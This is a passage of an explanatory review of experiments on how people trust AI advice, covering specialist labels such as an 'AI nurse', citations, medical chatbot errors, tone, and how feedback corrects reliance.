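The credibility gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. Some of the extra caution about chest discomfort is reasonable, because a layperson can't confirm that chest pain is only reflux, and a mistake could be fatal, whereas an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes time and money. Even so, participants rated correct advice as less credible because it surprised them, whichever source it came from.

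### Who responded to the specialist label

People's ratings of the AI nurse varied with their trust in doctors. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but scepticism was not significantly correlated with competence ratings for ChatGPT (−0.04) or the human nurse (−0.08).

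The label may have raised trust among some people and lowered it among others, which could produce an average effect close to zero. The study's regression coefficients imply that someone one standard deviation more sceptical than average would rate the AI nurse's competence about 0.2 points above ChatGPT's on the seven-point scale, while someone one standard deviation less sceptical would rate it about 0.3 points below.

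Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it combined signs of medical expertise with independence from the medical profession. ChatGPT was equally independent but had no medical label. If the same held for real products, it would be worrying, because a specialist label would most persuade the people least likely to check the answer with a doctor. But the label could also help a good tool reach people who avoid doctors.

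The correlation is weak, though, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's competence ratings, and the researchers had not predicted it. Landrum told Dolan (2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*) that this part of the work was "very exploratory" and that her group was checking whether the finding held in another study.

### Why the label made no difference on average

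Each participant saw only one source, so nobody compared the AI nurse with ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues think this may have weakened the effect of the descriptions. It can't be the whole explanation, because Koh and Sundar's 124 wine shoppers also saw only one version each and still responded to specialisation. Whether people see one source or several still matters in practice, because a hospital buying a tool compares several, while a patient who opens her clinic's app may see just one.

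ChatGPT's familiar name may also have cancelled out the AI nurse's advantage in apparent expertise. If using generative AI had made people favour ChatGPT, experienced users should have preferred ChatGPT to the AI nurse more strongly than the 29% of participants who had never used generative AI. Landrum and colleagues found no significant sign of this in ratings of competence (P = 0.34) or benevolence (P = 0.60). But people who have never used ChatGPT have often heard of it, so its reputation could still have helped.

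In an earlier experiment that did not mention a brand, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024, *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*) showed 199 people in the UK short arguments about health, finance and politics. The health argument promoted a fictional stomach drug called Celunova. Some participants read that an argument was "AI-generated", and others that it came from "an AI that has been explicitly trained on medical data", or on data from one of the other fields. Participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely a character in a dialogue was to be persuaded.

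| | "AI-generated" | AI trained on the field's data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | +1.5 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | +5.2 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | +7.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the specialist label had no clear effect even without a well-known competitor. But with about 50 people per label, each difference has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The study also found no significant difference between a medical doctor (76.8) and "an average UK citizen" (71.2) as the source of the health argument, so it might easily have missed an effect of medical training data too.

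In Teigen and colleagues' pilot study, by contrast, participants rated the expert sources as significantly more reliable than the ordinary ones. People may believe that a specialist AI is more reliable when asked about the label, but give the label little weight when they have an argument to read.

Another possibility is that people already think general models are competent at everything. Consistent with this, ChatGPT's competence score of 4.88 was above the midpoint of the scale. But the human nurse scored 5.60, so a specialist AI had room to score higher than ChatGPT. The explanation therefore requires a more specific belief among participants, that medical training adds little to what ChatGPT can already do.

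The belief that specialist tools are more reliable than general ones would be defensible for some tools and wrong for others. Medical models have often failed to beat the general models they came from once researchers tuned the prompts, but several clinical products outperformed general models in the NOHARM test of harmful advice. Someone who ignores every specialist label won't be misled by the uninformative ones, but will also miss any useful information in the others.

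Finally, the cue may have been too weak. The AI nurse was only a name and a short description, without the interface, hospital logo or track record that a real product might have. Inattention is an unlikely explanation because the researchers removed participants who couldn't identify the source, but this also means the results don't cover people who overlook labels in everyday use.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read identical medical advice attributed to a human physician, an AI, or a physician and an AI working together. They rated the physician's advice as more reliable than the AI's, but the physician's involvement did not make the AI's advice seem any more reliable. A physician's involvement is a different cue from specialised training, but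 one might have expected it to reassure people more.

These explanations make different predictions, and fairly simple experiments could separate them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the sources | Show some people one tool and others both | The specialist leads only when people see both |
| ChatGPT's brand helped it | Compare general and medical versions of ChatGPT, and of an unknown AI | Medical labels help within each brand, and ChatGPT beats the unknown AI |
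| People think general models are good at medicine | Tell half the participants about general models' medical errors | The specialist leads only among people who read about the errors |
| The cue was weak | Add a hospital's name, an approval or test results | The specialist's lead grows as the cue gets stronger |

OpenAI has announced a product called ChatGPT Health, so researchers could test the medical version of ChatGPT with a real name.

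### Separating "expert" from "AI"

A specialist label on an AI system identifies the source as both an AI and an expert, and one of these descriptions may raise trust while the other lowers it. To separate these effects, an experiment has to compare an expert AI with an ordinary one, which two large studies of labels did not do.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give the labels the best chance of making a difference.

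The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support was only 0.1 points higher among people who saw the expert AI label than among those who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Disbelief in the label can't explain these results, since 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label believed it.

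If the two parts of the label simply add together, then:

*effect of "expert AI" = effect of "AI" + effect of "expert"*

Gallegos and colleagues found that the combined effect of the words "expert" and "AI" was close to zero. Neither word may have had an effect, or "AI" may have lowered the result by, say, three points while "expert" raised it by the same amount. Reis and colleagues' results make the second possibility plausible in medicine, where the word "AI" lowered people's ratings. However, their study didn't test an "expert AI" label, and people may judge political arguments differently from medical advice. Gallegos and colleagues' no-label group also wasn't a neutral baseline, because 31% of its members guessed that an AI had written the message.

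An expert label has a clearer effect when it refers to a human professional. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 Americans to rate advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt. They wrote each piece of advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, without changing the recommendation or the main facts. They then gave each version the matching label, the wrong label or no label.

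The planner label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label, and ratings of the message's clarity, reasoning and fit by 0.19. The AI label made no significant difference to either. Writing style had broader effects than the labels, and advice in the planner's style scored better whether or not it carried the planner label.

Labelling someone a planner implies a qualification and someone to hold responsible, as well as knowledge of finance, while "trained on financial data" implies only the knowledge. This may be why expert labels seem to increase trust in people more than in AI systems, but Kapadia and colleagues didn't test a finance-specific AI against a general one. Their label for the planner also combined being human with being an expert, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

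All of these results concern what people say they think. In their second experiment, Reis and colleagues also offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. Participants saved the link at similar rates, 19.3% after reading the physician's advice and 18.5% after reading the AI's, even though people said they were less willing to follow the AI. This suggests that a label can change ratings without changing what people do, although saving a link is a much smaller step than taking a medicine.

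### When the specialist is wrong

None of the AI-label studies above varied whether the advice was correct. Landrum told Dolan this was the biggest caveat to her own study, which tested how people evaluate health advice, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. A specialist label could leave average trust unchanged and still make people worse at catching errors.

In a hypothetical example, two tools each give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and differ only in their labels.

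| | General label | Specialist label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All answers accepted | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

If a specialist label led people to accept 40% more of a tool's errors but left their average acceptance of its advice unchanged, a study that measured only the average would find no effect. The authority heuristic predicts something like this rise in accepted errors, because people who rely on the label examine the content less. It would be the most harmful effect a specialist label could have, and an experiment that uses only accurate advice can't detect it.

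An experiment in January 2024 varied both the source and its accuracy, but used no label. Researchers gave 199 Americans three obscure general-knowledge questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, along with an AI assistant's answers. Some participants saw answers written by ChatGPT, while others saw answers in the form of Google's "featured snippets", which are extracts from web pages. Participants gained five cents for a correct answer and lost five cents for a wrong one.

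Participants who learned that the assistant's second answer was wrong rated their trust at 4.20 out of 7 on the next question, compared with 4.66 for those who had received a correct answer. Which of the two systems the answers came from made no significant difference to average trust, how often people followed the advice or how much trust fell after the error. But participants didn't know which system they were reading, and neither was a specialist, so the experiment tested the wording of the answers rather than the reputation of their source.

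Other experiments have put errors into AI advice and varied the cues that accompany it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts these cues into features of the response, such as sources and disclaimers, and descriptions of how accurate the AI is in a given context. A specialist label fits neither category, and as of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have independently varied whether a language model is labelled a specialist and how accurate its answers are.

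The closest study is the speed-dating experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in which clear evidence of poor performance nearly eliminated the effect of a claimed accuracy score on trust. The effect of a specialist label might be harder to eliminate. Seeing a "95% accurate" model fail half the time shows people that the claim doesn't describe its performance on those cases, but someone who sees a medical AI make a mistake can still think of it as a specialist that got a hard question wrong.

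An experiment that crossed labels with errors would have to be large. Landrum and colleagues' credibility scores varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 1.07 points. With one score per person, researchers would need about 900 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a label had changed the effect of an error by 0.2 points. They would need fewer people if each person judged many answers, some right and some wrong. That design would also directly measure how many errors people accept under each label.

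## Which features of an answer raise trust whether or not it is right?

Specialised products differ from general chatbots in their names and in how their answers look. A clinical tool typically lists journal articles beneath each answer, a legal tool links to cases, and answers from both tend to read like a reference book.

Some of these features are evidence about a tool's accuracy. A tool that cites sources can usually search, and general models did better at legal research when they could search. A lawyer who knows nothing else about two tools therefore has some reason to prefer the one with citations. But if that tool cites sources for every answer, including the wrong ones, she can't use the presence of citations to decide which answers to reject, although she might be able to use their contents.

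### Citations and trust ratings

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when participants moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, which were the top Google results for the answer. Others got addresses picked at random from the citations for other people's questions.

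Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that irrelevant citations raised it by 0.27 points less. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points is too small to distinguish from chance, although the paper's abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the estimates look more precise than they are.

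The penalty for irrelevant citations is doubtful. Participants could find out that a citation was irrelevant only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). For those checks alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, each would have to have reduced trust by about 2.7 points. But trust in answers whose irrelevant citations people had checked averaged 7.55, only 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Trust also didn't fall on the questions after such a check. Chance differences between the two groups, of 87 and 110 people, may explain much of the penalty.

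Participants trusted an answer less if they had checked its citations. Checking may not have lowered their trust, because they chose which citations to check and may have picked answers they already doubted. This would fit the researchers' theory, in which trusting someone means being willing not to monitor them. Irrelevant citations seemed to stop raising trust once people had looked at them, since trust in those answers was no higher than in answers without citations.

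A much larger experiment gives better evidence about bad citations. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, and broken, invalid or made-up links raised both as much as valid ones did. However, the links had a significant effect on only three of the nine topics, which did not include vaccines or healthcare.

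Some participants also saw what percentage of users had found the answer helpful. The researchers picked these percentages at random, so the numbers were unrelated to accuracy, but participants trusted answers with high percentages more than those with low ones.

### Citations and decisions

Trust ratings don't show whether people accept more wrong answers when those answers have citations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They had 308 Americans each answer eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is calculated from the other two.

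| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Participants who saw only an answer accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors tended to match people's own guesses.

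Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers, by ten points. But when answers had both explanations and sources, as they usually do in clinical and legal tools, people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they had neither.

The same sources that helped people spot wrong answers also made them rate those answers more highly. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43. From ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that sources made errors more convincing. This may be why the two experiments on trust ratings make citations look more dangerous than Kim and colleagues' study does.

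Forty-five participants wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. Others wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources. People opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of answer. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A product with worse sources would help its users less, but it might gain as much trust if Li and Aral's result holds.

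### When people notice bad medical advice

Two studies of medical chatbots reached very different conclusions about how well people notice errors. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The chatbot's advice was accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the accurate advice.

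In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They took 150 patients' questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians assessed the AI's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy. In the main comparison, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. Trust averaged 4.26 out of 5 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.06 for low-accuracy ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers.

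The doctors' low score is weak evidence that people prefer AI to doctors. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) notes that doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily and were probably trying to be useful rather than thorough. This limitation doesn't affect the comparison between the AI's better and worse answers.

The table below compares both studies with Theta's answers that had no explanations or sources. "Accepted" means participants called the advice accurate in the first study, called it valid in the second and gave the same answer as the AI in the third. The figures for Denecke and Gabarron are averages calculated from their results for each conversation.

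| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denecke and Gabarron | 75.2% | 22.6% | 52.6 points |
| Shekar and colleagues | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |

The measures differ too much for an exact comparison. Denecke and Gabarron let people answer "neutral", for example, which lowers both percentages they report. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

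The errors were easier to spot in Denecke and Gabarron's study. When the chatbot told someone with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, only 11% of participants called this accurate. When it attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, which sounds more plausible, 36% called it accurate. The order of the conversations may also have helped participants spot errors. The researchers didn't shuffle them, and in their numbering each piece of inaccurate advice comes straight after accurate advice about the same complaint. A participant who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack could compare the next answer with that advice.

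Shekar's participants had no such comparison, and many of the questions were obscure. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Few laypeople could tell that anything was wrong with GPT-3's answer. Style didn't help them either, since the researchers found no significant differences in the answers' length, sentiment or readability. Participants found the AI's low-accuracy answers almost as easy to understand as its high-accuracy ones (4.48 and 4.58 out of 5), and both easier than the doctors' (3.97).

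The definition of a bad answer also differed. Shekar and colleagues classed an answer as low-accuracy even when one of four physicians said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". Some of these answers may have been acceptable, which would narrow the gap in trust. Denecke and Gabarron classified the advice themselves, without a clinician's review, and their inaccurate examples were more clearly wrong.

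A third difference is what participants already knew. Denecke and Gabarron chose common complaints that most people would understand, whereas Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people would get wrong. A doctor knows far more medicine than the participants in any of these studies and would probably reject the heartburn advice at once. But she is most likely to consult a clinical tool about something she doesn't know. There she may be closer to Kim's participants, though she has better background knowledge for judging a source.

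Neither medical study observed what people did with the advice. Shekar's participants said they would follow low-accuracy answers about as readily as high-accuracy ones (3.85 and 4.00 out of 5), but they were only imagining themselves in a patient's place. Someone with real chest pain might check the advice more carefully, or be too frightened to check it.

### Tone, warmth and personal context

Participants hardly noticed the difference when Denecke and Gabarron worded some of the chatbot's answers confidently and others tentatively, though confident wording might be expected to raise trust. For accurate advice, the published ratings of how confident the answers sounded average 5.39 out of 7 with confident wording and 5.33 with tentative wording. For inaccurate advice, they average 4.01 and 4.10. Inaccurate advice therefore sounded less confident by more than a point with either wording.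 People may have rated the tone partly by whether they agreed with the advice.

The study therefore can't show whether a difference in tone that people noticed would change their trust. It also didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. The disclaimers had no consistent relationship with whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, made the difference in tone much more obvious. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then decided again after talking to an AI assistant that argued against the experts.

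The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but presented them in four ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and it either explained its points in general terms or related them to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Participants noticed both changes, but neither had a detectable effect on how much they trusted the assistant.

Warmth or personal context alone made the assistant less persuasive. Participants' confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less on a 100-point scale than it did with the plain assistant. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they tested neither idea.

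None of this detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, including the plain, neutral one, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget went against the experts and rejected it after talking to the assistant. The task had no correct answer, so the result shows the assistant's influence but not whether people followed it into error.

These results don't rule out an effect of professional style, because a neutral tone is only one part of it. Kapadia and colleagues found that financial advice written like a planner's scored better even without a planner's label. In another of Shekar's experiments, telling people that a doctor had written the AI's answers raised trust in the high-accuracy answers but made no significant difference to the low-accuracy ones. However, the experiment divided only 100 people among three source labels, so it could easily have missed a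 smaller effect on the low-accuracy ones.

### Features that can expose an error

A feature helps a user find errors if it looks different when the answer is wrong and she can see the difference. The table sorts the features in these experiments by that test.

| Feature | How it could expose an error | Effect in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Source the user opens and reads | The source may contradict the answer | People whose answers came with sources accepted fewer wrong ones (Kim and colleagues) |
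| Explanation that contradicts itself | The user can compare its statements | People accepted fewer wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) |
| Explanation that is consistent but false | Only through outside knowledge | Explanations in general raised acceptance of wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) |
| Source nobody opens | It can't | Trust rose as much for invalid links as for valid ones (Li and Aral) |
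| Share of users who found the answer helpful | It can't if the figure is random | Higher figures produced more trust (Li and Aral) |
| Professional writing style | It can't if wrong answers share the style | Ratings rose (Kapadia and colleagues) |
| Warm tone | It can't | No detectable change in trust (Yazan and colleagues) |

How much an explanation helps people judge an answer depends on whether it makes the error visible. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim's experiment contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so more of their remaining errors would come with consistent explanations, which reassure people.

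Designers can make a source easier to check by putting the evidence next to the claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the steps and results of a data analysis. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either no explanation or the underlying code. The code was also evidence, but most readers would find a list of steps easier to follow.

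### How one citation can do either

One of Theta's questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The correct answer is no, because Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 430 to 440 million people, or about half. The correct version of the answer linked to the *CIA World Factbook* page on Brazil and to separate pages on the populations of Brazil and South America.

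Suppose Theta answers yes and gives the same three links. One reader sees that a source is the CIA, assumes somebody has checked the figures, and wrongly accepts the answer. Another follows the same links to the pages on Brazil and South America, divides one population by the other, and rejects it. A third might open only the *Factbook* page, which doesn't give the continent's total, and take Brazil's large population as confirmation.

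Whether citations reduce errors overall depends on how many readers resemble the second one. Let *c* be the share of readers who open the source, *r* the rise in acceptance of wrong answers among those who don't, and *d* the fall among those who do. Then:

*change in wrong answers accepted = r(1 − c) − dc*

As an invented example, say citations raise acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points (*r*) among readers who don't open them and lower it by 40 points (*d*) among readers who do. If a quarter of readers open the citations, overall acceptance of wrong answers falls by about six points. If only 5% do, it rises by about three points. The two effects cancel out when the share of readers who open them is *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*), which here is about 11%.

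People check references rarely enough for this to matter. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people used the references in several chatbots. ChatGPT's users used them most, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

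Even readers who open a source may miss the error. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people in Kim's study who checked the sources made better judgements but still sometimes relied on wrong answers. The fall, *d*, is smaller when the source appears to confirm the answer, as when a legal tool cites a real case for something the court didn't decide. If *d* were 10 points instead of 40, a third of readers would have to open the citation before it did more good than harm.

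## Do people correct their trust as they use a tool?

A lawyer who misses a mistake in a tool's answer may learn of it later, when a judge objects or a colleague reads the case. Enough of these discoveries should bring her trust closer to the tool's real accuracy, whatever its label or citations first led her to believe. In experiments, people learn this way when someone promptly tells them which answers were right, but they learn very little without that information.

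### Learning from a scorecard

The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues are the main earlier evidence that a model's record can outweigh claims about its accuracy. Before participants saw how the model had performed, its stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer, compared with 1.4% afterwards.

Their third experiment, with 1,042 people, isolated the effect of a model's track record. The model got 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right, then made the same 20 predictions for everyone. People followed it more in the second half if it had done better in the first, whatever accuracy the researchers had claimed for it. Even after the model had been right only 55% of the time, though, people followed it more if they had read that it was 90% accurate than if they had read 50%. An earlier experiment, which compared claims of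 60% and 90%, had found no significant difference after an equally poor record.

People seem to have judged the model by comparing its performance with their own. In the main experiment, average agreement with the model rose in every group after the scorecard, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate. The model scored 80%, below that claim, but only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well. A specialist who outperforms her tool might react differently to the same scorecard.

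A short record can also mislead. A model that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 of 20 predictions right (65% to 95%). Rechkemmer and Yin found that people gave heavy weight to the accuracy they observed over a small number of trials, and suggested that this may be irrational. A user would need to check about 200 answers from each tool to tell a 90% accurate one from an 80% accurate one with reasonable confidence.

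With quick feedback, people can learn even unusual relationships between an AI's confidence and its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used only an AI's reported confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. They improved steadily, even when the researchers reversed the relationship so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

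### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn as much from conversation with a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" and answered them again.

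In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often people switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback on the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second got none. In both, the final question was one the participant had felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have either a conversation or a one-line hint. To make persuasion harder, it ended with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The table shows how often people switched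 to the adviser's answer after a conversation.

| Final question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied on the always-right assistant far more than on the always-wrong one, but without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong assistant's 10-point lead in the last row isn't statistically significant, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. It doesn't show that people preferred bad advice, but they hadn't learned to avoid it.

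In the third experiment the assistant's final answer was always wrong, so the 67% figure is the share of people who gave up a correct answer on its advice after seeing it prove reliable. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but it makes the adviser's rare errors harder to catch. If the same holds for specialised products, which is an inference, users will miss more of a tool's remaining mistakes once its accuracy has earned their trust.

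The experiments differ from professional work in ways that could make real users either worse or better at correcting their trust. A tool that is wrong every time should be much easier to recognise than one that is wrong 10% of the time, so real users might learn even less without feedback. But GPT-4.5 was trying to defend its errors, and a clinical tool may defend an unintended error less strongly. The participants were also students at one American university, with no money at stake, and each had only five short conversations in a single session.

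### Why reliance starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained", though they had expected people to distrust the assistant until it proved itself. In the first experiment, people sided with the always-right assistant in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right assistant and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. Without feedback, none of the three rates changed systematically.

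Someone who starts with high trust has more to learn from failures than from successes. Suppose a user begins as if she had already seen a tool get nine out of ten answers right. Four more right answers would raise her estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 93% (13 out of 14). Four wrong answers instead would lower it to 64% (nine out of 14). If nobody tells her which answers were right, her estimate stays at 90%.

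But people can also come to rely more on a tool when feedback confirms that it was right. In the third experiment, people followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it, a statistically significant difference. Reliance had more room to grow on these questions because people started out sure of their own answers.

Some of what looks like high initial trust is a response to the AI's arguments. In the third experiment, assistants that could hold a conversation persuaded 42% of people on the final question, while a one-line message stating the answer persuaded 17%. If people had just assumed the AI was right, the one-line message should have persuaded almost as many.

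People without feedback still noticed some errors. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted the always-wrong assistant's answer 53% of the time and the always-right assistant's answer 83% of the time. Yet they trusted the two equally on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

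When people get no feedback, they can judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) separately varied how often advisers were right and how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants' stated trust followed agreement, not accuracy. Agreement still affected trust when participants got feedback.

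How much agreement reveals depends on how good the user's own judgement is. On two-choice questions, if a user is right with probability *u* and a tool with probability *t*, and their errors are independent, then:

*share of answers on which they agree = ut + (1 − u)(1 − t)*

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate tool on 82% of questions and with a 70% accurate one on 66%, so she can tell the tools apart without seeing the correct answers. A user who is right half the time will agree with each tool on 50% of questions. Jones and colleagues' participants were like this second user, because the researchers chose first-round questions so that each person had got exactly half of them wrong. Agreement can also mislead experts who make the same mistakes as a tool, because their answers and the tool's then seem to confirm each other.

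Rules of thumb like this can also lead to too little trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which people with limited feedback adopted shortcuts that caused both overreliance and underreliance. Trust can also fail to rise when a tool improves. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people who corrected a system on tasks with objective answers trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not their corrections had improved it. Correcting a system presumably draws attention to its errors. A radiologist who spent months fixing a tool's output might therefore underrate the next version, though the experiments didn't test medical tools.

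### AI advisers and human ones

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired some of them so that one advised the other. The human advisers had the same instructions as the AI, which was now GPT-5. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, their final answer matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations where adviser and recipient disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%.

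A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for humans were 51% and 45%, which are not significantly different.

The human advisers' poor explanations may have cancelled out the trust they gained by being right. Feedback might confirm an adviser's answer, but the reasoning would still sound incompetent. The advisers were ordinary participants, often arguing for an answer they hadn't chosen. Even when that answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

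This experiment doesn't show that people trust AI more than human experts. In Landrum and colleagues' study, participants rated a human nurse above both AI sources when all three gave identical advice. Jones and colleagues instead let the advisers write their own arguments, and GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. They also didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Most people who talked to the AI recognised it, but about half of those who talked to a human thought they had been talking to an AI.

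### Distrusting a system and using it anyway

People can change what they say about a system without changing how they use it. In the first of these experiments, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer on the final question. In the second, people without feedback correctly reported that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but they relied on both equally.

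In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), students described a similar split between trust and use in their own lives. The researchers interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They said AI systems hallucinated and were bad at mathematics, but used them heavily because the systems were private and always available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

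A study of eight volunteers at one university can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. The researchers also relied on what students said about their habits instead of recording what they did. A junior doctor who hesitates to wake a consultant might behave the same way, but that is a guess. If she did, learning that a tool is less accurate than she thought might lower her opinion of it without making her use it less.

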